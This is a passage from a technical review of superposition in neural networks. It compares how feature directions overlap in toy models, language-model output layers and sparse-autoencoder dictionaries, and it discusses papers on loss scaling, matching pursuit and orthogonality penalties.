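Scherlis and others also worked out when features should share dimensions. Their model assumes that features are independent and have mean zero. The most important features get a dimension each and the least important get none. Features in between can receive a fractional capacity if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. An on/off feature with its mean subtracted has kurtosis above 3 if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs, so in this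 model sparsity favours superposition.

One weakness of capacity as a measurement is that it ignores the sign of an overlap, so two features have a capacity of 1/2 each whether their directions are identical or opposite. Toy models can produce both cases. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath analysed two features in one dimension and found that frequent, important features can both have weights of about 1/√2. A tied readout, which reuses those weights, then returns the average of the two features in place of each one.

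Capacity also depends on vector length. Two opposite vectors with lengths 1 and 1/2 have capacities of 0.8 and 0.2, but scaling both to unit length would give 1/2 each. The capacities of n random directions in d dimensions add up to about d × n/(n + d), which approaches the maximum of d as n/d grows. The total is two-thirds of d when n = 2d and 97% of d for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

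### Overlap and width in a larger toy model

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how overlap changes with width, to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power of model size. It uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, trained on squared error, with unequal feature frequencies. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its active values are uniform between 0 and 2. In most runs, an average of one feature was active at a time. The largest models had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. A second set had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions.

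Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. With strong enough decay, only about d features kept columns of substantial length. They also used a negative weight decay that pushed each column towards length 1, so the model represented all n features.

With little superposition, the loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features, where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. How fast the loss fell with the width d therefore depended on the frequencies. If the frequency p_i of feature i is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/d^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for very different frequency distributions. In the largest models, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponentially decreasing frequencies, 1.0 for a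 power law and 0.89 for a linear decrease.

If only feature j is active, it adds an error of about w_i·w_j to the reading of feature i, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which is about 1/d for well-spread directions. Liu and colleagues checked this on the trained columns, whose lengths clustered just above and just below 1. The group above 1 contained the more frequent features, about d²/2 of them, or all n once d²/2 exceeded n. Its mean-square overlap was close to the Welch bound for that number of directions. Rare features overlapped more, with a mean-square overlap near 1 in some models. If the frequencies are very uneven, these rare features can account for most of the loss, which then falls as about 1/d^(2(α−1)).

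A mean squared cosine close to the Welch bound is weak evidence of an optimised arrangement, because random directions also come close. For 50 directions in 10 dimensions, the bound is 0.082 and random directions give 0.100. For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.0090 and random directions give 0.0100. A measurement would have to be accurate to within a few percent to distinguish an arrangement at the bound from a random one.

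Liu and colleagues have better evidence from the variance of the absolute cosines, which is zero for an ETF and about 0.36/d for random directions. In most of their models, the variance for the frequent features was far below that of random vectors, so training had made the overlaps more equal than they would be by chance. The exceptions were mainly models with very uneven feature frequencies, where the most frequent features may benefit from having more space than the others.

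### Token vectors in language models

Liu and colleagues then measured the output layers of four families of open language models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). They scaled every token vector to unit length and computed the cosine between every pair. The mean squared cosine roughly followed 1/d, but the researchers did not fit an exponent because the points were so noisy.

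The exponents they do report for language models describe the loss. They evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^a + constant

with one C and one a for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they took from earlier work that the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35. Their own fit to the sizes of these models showed that the number of parameters grows as d^2.52. Together, the two relations give an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for width.

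Random directions give a mean-square overlap of exactly 1/d, for any number of tokens. With 50,000 tokens in 1,600 dimensions, a perfect tight frame would lower this by only 3.2%. The 1/d scaling therefore cannot show that training arranged the token vectors efficiently. Testing that would require comparing the variance of their absolute cosines with the value for random vectors, as Liu and colleagues did for the toy models.

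Adding the same vector to every token vector changes all the token scores equally. This leaves the predictions the same, because softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, but it can change every cosine. Subtracting the mean token vector is therefore reasonable here, unlike for SAE decoder columns, but the procedure Liu and colleagues describe does not include it. In 4,096 dimensions, a shared component that raises the average cosine to 0.016 would double the mean squared cosine. Differences in this component between models could account for some of the noise.

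### From overlap to language-model loss

Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the toy model's argument about squared errors does not carry over directly. Liu and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the final activation points exactly along the vector of the correct token i and has length 1. The loss is then

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(w_i·w_j/‖w_i‖ − ‖w_i‖))

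If the overlaps and the sum are small, this is approximately

exp(−‖w_i‖) × [(n − 1) + Σ_{j≠i} w_i·w_j/‖w_i‖ + ½ Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j/‖w_i‖)²]

The first term in the brackets does not depend on the directions. The second would be about zero if positive and negative overlaps cancelled. Liu and colleagues expect it to be slightly positive, because tokens that can continue the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", have similar vectors. They assume that this term does not change with width. That leaves the third term, which falls as 1/d if the squared cosines do and the vectors' lengths stay the same. In the models they measured, the average length of the token vectors did not change much with width.

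The approximation is sensitive to the assumed vector lengths. With 50,000 tokens, the sum is small only if the token vectors are longer than ln 50,000, or about 11. The assumed length of the final activation matters more. The normalisation layer before the output typically produces vectors of length √d, apart from a learned rescaling. If the rescaling did not remove this factor, the effect of an overlap on the scores would be √d times larger and would no longer shrink as the model gets wider.

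An exponent near 1 is not enough to show that overlap is the cause. Wider language models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement must come from better processing in the additional layers. They also cite an earlier model in which loss is proportional to 1/width because noise is averaged over many units that do the same task. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism connecting superposition to language-model loss has yet to be established.

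If the idealised calculation holds, random token vectors would produce the same 1/d scaling as an ETF, so the argument does not need an optimised arrangement. The finding that the overlaps look random in this respect therefore counts against efficient packing, but not against superposition as a cause of the scaling.

### Dropped features below a critical width

Guo and colleagues found that the 1/d scaling holds only above a certain width. They trained the same kind of toy model on 10,000 equally frequent and important features, with an average of 50 active. In narrow models, the features still split into two groups, one with columns of substantial length and one with columns close to zero. As the width increased, the first group grew until the model represented every feature. Models of every width represented more than d features, so the narrow ones used superposition too.

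The reason is a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs the same at every width, while representing it causes interference that falls with width and grows with the number of active features. The critical width at which the model represents every feature grows as k log(n/k), which is 265 for these settings before multiplying by a constant. Below it, most of the loss comes from dropped features and depends only weakly on width. Far above it, the loss approaches

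2σ²k² ln(n/k) / (nd)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's value.

Guo and colleagues predicted these results by treating the interference as normally distributed noise with variance set by the Welch bound. They note that random directions give nearly the same variance when a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. The prediction agreed well with both the number of represented features and the loss, so treating the directions as random is enough to explain the loss in this setting.

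The mean square overlap over all pairs is not enough when features have unequal frequencies. For wide models, the random approximation predicts the same loss as with equal frequencies if the average number of active features stays the same, but the measured loss was lower. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed small differences in frequency and found that more frequent features should get higher leverage and so receive less interference. The mean square would hardly change with this adjustment because it weights rare and frequent features equally.

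### Squared error and fourth-power loss

The training loss can affect the arrangement far more than any of these factors. Borobia and colleagues compared squared error with the fourth power of the error, as described earlier for 50 hidden neurons. They extended this comparison to 400 small networks, including untrained controls. Each network has to apply a ReLU to n separate inputs using d hidden neurons, usually with n = 2d. Each input is nonzero with a probability of 1% or 2%, and nonzero values are uniform between −1 and 1.

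The table gives R, the lowest mean-square interference that the directions allow divided by the floor, and the exact limit for the worst feature. A linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature if the number of active features is below that limit. All the networks have n = 2d, and the trained ones had inputs active with a probability of 1%.

| Hidden neurons | R, squared error | R, fourth power | R, untrained | Limit, squared error | Limit, fourth power | Limit, untrained |
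|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Squared-error training left the directions at 19 to 32 times the floor, while the fourth power brought them almost exactly to it. But untrained random directions were also within 2% of the floor, so the limits are better evidence of what fourth-power training achieved. Those limits were higher than for random directions at every width, by 42% at 50 neurons but only 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained all networks for the same 50,000 steps, so the widest ones may have needed longer. The gain came from training the directions, because when they froze random directions at 100 neurons and trained only the readout, the limit was 4.1, compared with 6.0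 when they trained both.

The figures of Borobia and colleagues suggest that column lengths differ so much under squared error because these networks largely ignore about half of the features. In the separate runs described earlier, with 100 features and 50 neurons, leverage ranged from 0.009 to 0.994 under squared error, but only from 0.48 to 0.52 under the fourth power. The squared-error runs had a mean squared error of 0.00083, the same as a network that computed 50 features perfectly and always returned zero for the other 50. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, which happens on 1% of inputs. Since half of the features are ignored, the average over all 100 is 0.01 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.00083.

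A simplified linear version of the task shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one of 100 features is active at value 1, and a linear map through 50 dimensions must reproduce all 100 values. The table compares a map that represents only 50 of the features with one that treats all 100 equally.

| Strategy | Errors | Sum of squares, averaged over features | Sum of fourth powers, averaged over features |
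|---|---|---|---|
| Serve 50 features, ignore 50 | 0 for a served feature, 1 for an ignored one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serve all 100 equally | 0.5 on the active feature, about 0.05 on each of the others | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The two strategies have the same loss under squared error, because 100 errors of 0.1 add up to the same loss as one error of 1. Under the fourth power, the 100 small errors add up to only a hundredth of the loss from the single large one, so spreading the error over all the features is much better. The actual task also includes a ReLU, which a neuron devoted to one feature computes exactly. This could make ignoring some features the better strategy under squared error.

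The ratios of 19 to 32 therefore probably reflect neglected features more than crowded directions. Scaling columns to unit length would hide the neglect, so it is best to report the column lengths alongside any overlap. The fourth-power networks had a lower ratio but a higher mean squared error, 0.00119.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

Classifiers can produce an actual ETF, but for a different reason. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which continuing to train a classifier long after it has fitted its data makes the class vectors in its output layer approach a simplex ETF. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use "simplex ETF" for an ETF with one more direction than dimensions, such as the triangle in the plane. Every pair of directions in a simplex ETF of n directions has a cosine of −1/(n − 1).

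Such a classifier usually has fewer classes than dimensions, so its class vectors could all be perpendicular. Ten class vectors that form a simplex in a 512-dimensional layer instead have pairwise cosines of −0.11. Their mutual coherence is therefore 0.11, while the lowest possible value in that layer is zero. The simplex meets the Welch bound only within the nine dimensions it spans.

The cosines are negative because each input belongs to exactly one class, so evidence for one class is also evidence against the others. Subtracting the mean from ten perpendicular vectors of equal length produces exactly a simplex. This doesn't change the classifier's predictions, because it shifts every score equally and softmax depends only on score differences. In superposition, several features can be active on the same input, and their directions overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them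 perpendicular. A language model's token vectors cannot form a simplex, since 50,000 of them would need 49,999 dimensions.

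## Measurements on sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

The dictionary of a trained SAE is the closest available thing to a list of a real network's features, because SAEs are trained to find feature directions, while token vectors and MLP columns are only assumed to represent features. Researchers have measured the overlap between dictionary directions both across the whole dictionary and only among directions that are active on the same input. The two measurements can rank the same SAEs in opposite orders.

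### Coherence and rank in dictionaries for a vision model

Fel and colleagues learned dictionaries of 2,000 directions from the activations of the vision model DINOv2, with 90% of the feature values at zero. Three of their six methods were SAEs whose nonlinearities were ReLU, TopK (which keeps only the k largest values) and JumpReLU (which keeps values above a learned threshold). Two were older matrix-factorisation methods, semi-NMF and convex NMF. The sixth was their own relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE), which builds each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres plus a small correction.

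Alongside mutual coherence, they reported two measures of how many dimensions a dictionary really uses:

stable rank = ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖²

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Both ranks equal d for a tight frame and fall as the coverage becomes less even. For unit-length directions, 1 divided by the stable rank is the largest average squared cosine that the directions have with any single axis, so a low stable rank indicates a shared component. The effective rank depends on all the singular values. Coherence cannot replace either rank because it depends only on the closest pair of directions.

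| Method | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.838 | 86.8 | 363 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.728 | 141.6 | 372 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.560 | 128.0 | 371 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.999 | 5.4 | 186 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.999 | 6.7 | 289 | 55.5% |
| RA-SAE | 0.973 | 5.9 | 310 | 89.3% |
| Random directions (calculated) | 0.18 | 293 | about 730 | – |

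The last row gives typical values for 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width Fel and colleagues state for DINOv2. Every trained dictionary contains at least one pair of directions far closer together than chance would produce. The stable ranks are also below the random value, by a factor of two to three for the first three SAEs and about 50 for the other methods.

The effective ranks are harder to judge because DINOv2 comes in versions with different dimensions. If the figures describe a 768-dimensional version, values of 363 to 372 would mean that the first three SAEs use only about half of the layer's dimensions. If they describe the smaller, 384-dimensional version, these SAEs cover the space almost as evenly as 2,000 random directions, which would have an effective rank of about 374. The other two comparisons would still hold in 384 dimensions, where random directions have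 a coherence of about 0.26 and a stable rank of about 186.

Fel and colleagues prefer low stable ranks, which they interpret as a sign of structure, such as families of related concepts. A stable rank of 5.9 implies a mean-square overlap of at least 0.028, about 22 times the value for random directions in 768 dimensions, but a shared offset could explain this overlap just as well. Brzozowski and Chung measured a mean cosine of 0.298 between uncentred DINOv2 cluster centres, and an offset of that size alone would keep the stable rank below about 3.4.

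These figures can also change from one training run to the next. When Fel and colleagues retrained the TopK SAE with different random seeds and matched the directions across runs as well as possible, the pairs had an average cosine of only 0.54. Measuring overlap on several runs is therefore safer.

### Forty released matrices and their random controls

Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released matrices with random directions of the same number and dimension. They scaled every column to unit length and computed R, the least interference possible with those directions divided by the floor. R exceeds 1 only if leverage is uneven.

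Of the 40 matrices, 24 are SAE decoders and 16 are MLP output matrices from one language model, LFM2.5-350M. Borobia and colleagues sometimes refer to all 40 as SAEs, but their list of results supports this split. The table shows the SAEs.

| Language model | SAEs | Directions | Dimensions | R, trained SAEs | R, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 1.0055 to 1.1849 | 1.0001 |
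| Qwen3.5-2B | 4 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 1.0306 to 1.1704 | 1.0001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1.0178 to 1.2018 | 1.0000 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 4,084 to 65,536 | 768 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 36,864 | 576 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 | 1.0001 |

The MLP matrices, which have 4,608 columns in 1,024 dimensions, also all had a higher R than their random control, and the lowest was 1.0083. Across all 40 matrices, R ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0005 for the seven random controls. Borobia and colleagues drew only one control for each shape, but random leverages vary so little at these sizes that more draws would hardly change the result.

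The difference is consistent but modest. At the highest value, mean-square interference is 20% greater than random directions would have under their best readout, so a typical error is about 10% larger.

R depended more on the layer than on dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. All three Qwen models had their highest R at a middle layer and their lowest at the deepest layer sampled, but SmolLM2 and LFM2.5 did not follow this pattern.

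The three Pythia SAEs come from the same layer and differ only in width. As the number of directions rose from 4,084 to 32,768 and then 65,536, R changed very little, from 1.067 to 1.075 and 1.073, but the standard deviation of the leverages, divided by their mean, rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and 0.47. The two measures can change by different amounts because low leverages affect R the most. Suppose a tenth of the features have 1.5 times the average leverage and the rest share the remainder equally. At high load, R is then about 1.02. If a tenth have half the average leverage instead, the standard deviation is the same, but R is about 1.05.

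The leverage formula given earlier implies that a linear readout with a threshold must fail for at least one feature in each of the 40 matrices once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. This is 4 to 40 fewer active features than for random directions in a matrix of the same shape. The result is a worst-case one, and the SAEs often operate beyond the point where any dictionary of their size must fail. Even if all leverages were equal, failure would be guaranteed by 48 active features in the 2,048-dimensional Qwen models, whose SAEs use 50 active latents, and by 26 in SmolLM2, whose SAEs use 64.

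Borobia and colleagues also note that R and the failure threshold come from the same leverages, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They did not test whether dictionaries with a higher R are worse at reconstructing activations or steering a model.

### SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model

Fitting an SAE might produce uneven leverage regardless of the data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of SAEs released by the research group EleutherAI, one for SmolLM2-135M and the other for a copy of the model with random, untrained weights. Both sets used the same training recipe, data and ten layers. The SAEs for the untrained copy are controls and do not count towards the 40 matrices.

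| Layer | R, trained model | R, untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0512 | 1.0038 |
| 3 | 1.0105 | 1.0045 |
| 6 | 1.0216 | 1.0057 |
| 9 | 1.0207 | 1.0061 |
| 12 | 1.0302 | 1.0063 |
| 15 | 1.1160 | 1.0063 |
| 18 | 1.1351 | 1.0064 |
| 21 | 1.0253 | 1.0063 |
| 24 | 1.0355 | 1.0065 |
| 27 | 1.0319 | 1.0065 |

The SAEs for the untrained copy were almost at the floor in every layer, so most of the excess depends on what the model learned. SAE training still accounts for some of the excess, since random directions have an R of only 1.0001. The untrained copy's excess was 5% of the trained model's at layer 18, but 43% at layer 3.

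The result does not show that the model's own features have uneven leverage, because training a language model can also concentrate the variance of its activations in a few directions, and an SAE might adapt its dictionary to that. A low R does not indicate a good dictionary either, since the SAEs with the lowest values in this comparison came from an untrained network, which had no learned features.

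Dead latents may also contribute, because the two sets of SAEs could contain different numbers of them. Borobia and colleagues expect the widest dictionaries to have the most dead latents, which makes the comparison of Pythia SAEs less certain too. They acknowledge that the evidence about the cause comes from a single pair of models.

### Matching pursuit and features that are active together

R and coherence don't depend on which features fire together. Fel and colleagues' negative interference score, described earlier, accounts for co-firing when inner products are negative. The JumpReLU SAE had the lowest coherence of the six methods but the highest negative interference, at 243. The TopK SAE scored 136, the ReLU SAE 40 and RA-SAE 0.012.

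These scores depend on the scale of the feature values and leave out positive overlaps. If RA-SAE's directions share a large component, few pairs can have a negative inner product. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that its features interfere less.

Costa and colleagues designed an SAE that takes account of the features it has already found. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) has no separate encoder matrix and finds the active features one at a time:

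1. Subtract the decoder bias from the activation vector. The result is the first residual.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every dictionary direction.
3. Pick the direction with the largest inner product, and use that number as its feature value.
4. Subtract the direction, multiplied by its value, from the residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

After step 4, the residual is perpendicular to the direction w just picked, because w·(r − (w·r)w) = 0. MP-SAE guarantees this only for the latest direction, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit guarantees it for every direction picked so far. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that MP-SAE's residuals were often nearly perpendicular to the earlier directions as well.

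A example in the plane shows the effect on overlap. The directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₃ = (0, 1), and the activation vector is w₁ + 0.3w₃ = (1, 0.3). The tied readings are 1, 0.98 and 0.3, so a one-pass encoder that keeps the two largest would wrongly select w₁ and w₂. MP-SAE selects w₁ first and subtracts it, which leaves the residual (0, 0.3). Because w₂ is close to w₁, the subtraction lowers its reading from 0.98 to 0.18. The reading of w₁ falls to 0 and that of w₃ stays at 0.3, so MP-SAE correctly selects w₃ next.

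Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each SAE had 1,000 directions, and the main setting used 10 active features per image. MP-SAE had higher cumulative coherence (the Babel function) than the one-pass SAEs over the whole dictionary, but lower cumulative coherence among the directions active on the same image. Among the one-pass SAEs, the ReLU SAE had the highest cumulative coherence on both measurements and the TopK SAE had the lowest.

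MP-SAE also had the higher overlap across the dictionary and the lower overlap among active features in four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with dictionaries of 25 directions per dimension. Costa and colleagues state this result backwards in one sentence of their appendix, but their figure caption, their MNIST results and *From Flat to Hierarchical* all show the pattern described here.

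The MNIST dictionary suggests why. The directions with the largest average values looked like whole digits, and MP-SAE tended to pick them in its first steps. The directions it picked later looked more like pen strokes and refined the shape. Whole digits resemble one another, which would raise the overlap across the dictionary, but reconstructing a single image does not require several similar ones.

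Cumulative coherence cannot be higher for an active set than for the whole dictionary, because the maximum over the dictionary already includes every active set. Among 19,200 random directions in 768 dimensions, which is also 25 per dimension, a typical direction's nine largest absolute cosines add up to about 1.2, but its absolute cosines with nine randomly chosen directions add up to only about 0.26. Because random selection also produces this drop, the drop is not evidence of good selection. The evidence is that MP-SAE's active sets overlap less than those of the other SAEs, even though its dictionary overlaps more.

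Low overlap among the active features may also come from the algorithm instead of the data. Suppose the true features in the example above are w₁ at value 1.1 and w₂ at value 1, which together give the activation vector (1.9, 0.6). MP-SAE picks w₁ at 1.9 and then w₃ at 0.6. The reconstruction is perfect and the chosen directions are perpendicular, but the two true features have a cosine of 0.8.

The overlaps in an SAE dictionary can differ from those of the underlying features, and the error depends on the type of SAE. Measuring this error requires artificial data, where the true features are known. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used 20 known features in a hierarchy of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parents and children had perpendicular directions, while features on the same level could overlap. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs moved the child directions towards their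 parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which have an additional training objective for learning hierarchies, kept parents and children apart but introduced negative overlaps between siblings. MP-SAE reproduced the true overlaps between features on the same level when these were weak or moderate, but not when they were strong.

### Weighting overlaps by co-activation

Overlap among active features is closer to the interference that occurs than overlap across the whole dictionary, but it misses interference with inactive features. An active feature j whose direction overlaps with w_i disturbs the tied reading of feature i whether or not feature i is active. If feature i is active, its value is wrong, and if it is inactive, it receives a false reading, which a suitable threshold may remove. How often the two features fire together therefore determines which error their overlap causes more often.

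Cumulative coherence among active features reflects only errors in active values. Over the whole dictionary, it covers both kinds of error but also includes combinations of features that never occur. Borobia and colleagues prove a formula that weights the overlaps by how the features are really used. If every readout responds with 1 to its own feature, the squared interference, summed over all features, has the average

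tr(AᵀAC), with A = VᵀW − I

where C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, so its entries are the average products x_j x_l of the feature values. For 65,536 features, C would have over four billion entries, but it isn't necessary to compute it. The interference on one input is simply Ax = Vᵀ(Wx) − x, which leads to the following procedure:

1. Scale the decoder columns to unit length, and multiply the feature values by the original lengths. Scale each readout so that v_i·w_i = 1. For a tied readout, V = W.
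2. Run the SAE on a large sample of ordinary data, and keep the feature values x for each input.
3. Compute Wx, which is the reconstruction without its bias. Apply the readouts to get VᵀWx, and subtract x.
4. Average the squared result for each feature, separately for inputs on which it is active and inputs on which it is not.
5. Repeat the calculation with random unit directions and a tied readout, keeping the same feature values.
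6. Repeat it with the original directions after shuffling each feature's values across the inputs, independently of the other features.

The random directions in step 5 provide a baseline for the interference expected without any learned arrangement. Their average squared interference in a reading is the sum of the squared values of the other active features, divided by d. With 64 other features active at value 1 in 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.031, so a typical error is about 0.18. If the SAE has a separate readout, a fair comparison also requires using the best readout for the random directions.

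Shuffling in step 6 preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but removes any tendency for features to fire together. If the SAE gives features that fire together directions that overlap less, interference on active features should be lower in the real data than in the shuffled data. This comparison needs the separate averages from step 4, because an overall average could hide a shift from errors in active values to false readings on inactive features.

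For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, applying the readouts takes about 150 million multiplications per input, so a sample of 100,000 inputs is practical on a single GPU. Dead latents cause no interference in this calculation because their values are always zero. They can still receive false readings, so it is best to leave them out of the average over features.

A quicker alternative measures overlap only among the features active on each input. It averages the squared off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix of the active columns, which involves only 2,016 pairs when 64 features are active. Averaging over all inputs then weights each pair by how often both features are active, and the value for random directions is again 1/d.

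Both calculations rely on the feature values that the SAE assigns. If the SAE replaces a feature with one that overlaps less, as in the example with w₂ and w₃, the measured interference will be too low. Replacing Wx in step 3 with the activation vector minus the decoder bias adds the effect of anything the SAE failed to reconstruct, but it cannot reveal a wrong choice of features when the reconstruction is perfect.

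## Lowering coherence by training, and when lower is worse

The usual SAE training loss does nothing to keep dictionary directions apart. Adding a penalty on their overlaps lowers coherence, often with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Whether this improves the dictionary depends on its purpose, because some overlaps are errors of the SAE and others reflect which features occur together.

### Penalising the average overlap or the nearest neighbour

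Miller and colleagues add the squared off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix to the relative reconstruction error:

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖ + λ Σ_{i<j} (w_i·w_j)²

To save time, they compute the sum over only 1,024 columns, chosen at random at each step. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions the sum is about 227, so λ = 10⁻⁴ adds 0.023 to the loss. The columns must keep a fixed length, or the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking them.

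Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise only the closest neighbour of each direction:

penalty = (1/n) Σ_i (max_{j≠i} w_i·w_j)²

At every step they divide the 65,536 latents at random into eight chunks and search for neighbours only within each chunk. Computing the penalty every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well. The penalty uses signed cosines, so it ignores opposite directions, whose interference a ReLU can remove.

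At this load, the mean square of random directions is already within 4% of the Welch floor. A penalty on the mean square can therefore reduce it little further once the directions are as spread out as random ones, while a nearest-neighbour penalty acts mainly on the few close pairs. The nearest-neighbour penalty also compares a given pair far more often, because two latents share a chunk at about one step in eight but both appear in a random set of 1,024 at only one step in 4,096. Judging by their batch settings, Miller and colleagues trained for about 23,000 steps, so their penalty would have compared any given pair about six times.

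### Absorption and splitting

Korznikov and colleagues designed their penalty mainly to reduce feature absorption. As *SAEBench* (2025) explains, absorption occurs when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Representing a pig properly takes two active latents, but the SAE can use just one by building the mammal direction into the pig latent. The mammal latent then fires on every mammal except pigs.

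*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced this with four synthetic features. When they fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature fired only alongside a more frequent one, absorption appeared in the latents for both.

Absorption increases the cosine between decoder directions. Suppose "mammal" and the part of "pig" specific to pigs have perpendicular unit directions a and b. If both are equally strong, a pig latent that absorbs "mammal" points along a + b and has a cosine of 0.71 with the mammal latent. Penalising that cosine during training discourages absorption.

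In feature splitting, a general concept such as "mathematics" breaks up into several specific latents, such as "algebra" and "geometry". *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard tests for splitting and absorption, which use the first letters of words. A probe selects the latents that best detect a letter, and the absorption rate measures how often these latents miss it. A letter counts as split if adding another latent raises the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

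Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active latents, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than BatchTopK. In layer 20, the absorption rate was 0.095 for OrtSAE and 0.220 for BatchTopK. In layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the rates were 0.070 and 0.148. OrtSAE's share of variance explained was only 0.007 lower in both layer-20 comparisons.

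Their other evidence is weaker. They report 15% less feature composition, in which an SAE merges independent features such as "red" and "square" into one latent. They measured it by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder columns and recording how much of the columns' variance it explained. Directions that overlap less are harder to compress, whatever they represent. They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's directions had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine above 0.2. A random direction would meet that criterion too, since its nearest neighbour among 65,536 others typically has a cosine of only 0.09.

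### Uniform penalties and rare features

Korznikov and colleagues did not measure splitting, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, measured it in their own OrtSAEs. They also object that OrtSAE applies the same penalty to a pair of latents with similar directions however often they fire. A rarely firing or newly initialised latent has trained on few examples, so a strong penalty may push it away from a valid direction before it has settled.

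Their alternative, C²R, also finds each latent's nearest neighbour, but multiplies the squared cosine by the lengths of the two latents' activations across the batch:

penalty = (1/n) Σ_i (w_i·w_j)² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

Here j is the nearest neighbour of i, and z_i lists the values of latent i on all inputs in the batch. Negative cosines count as zero. The lengths make the penalty small for latents that rarely fire and increase the penalty for absorption. Suppose "mammal" has value 1 on 100 inputs, and the pig-specific feature also has value 1 on ten of them.

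| Arrangement | Total number of activations | Sum of activations | ‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 110 | 110 | 10 + 3.16 = 13.16 |
| Pig latent absorbs "mammal" | 100 | 104.1 | 9.49 + 4.47 = 13.96 |

Ordinary sparsity penalties depend on the first two numbers, so they favour absorption. Separate latents do better on the measure in the last column. This reversal depends on how much the general feature fires on its own. Jin and colleagues derived a condition for the reversal, which held in 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

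The next table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents. All columns except the last show averages over repeated runs with 100 active latents, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| SAE | Average nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.10% |
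| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.90% |
| Random directions (calculated) | 0.090 | – | – | – |

OrtSAE more than halved absorption here too, but the BatchTopK SAE had little splitting to reduce. The BatchTopK SAE needed a total of about 2.5 extra latents across all 26 letters and OrtSAE needed about 1.5, a difference within the margin of error.

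The dead latents partly support the objection. OrtSAE had about 3,000, compared with 600 for C²R and 40 for BatchTopK, but the count does not show whether the lost latents would have represented rare features.

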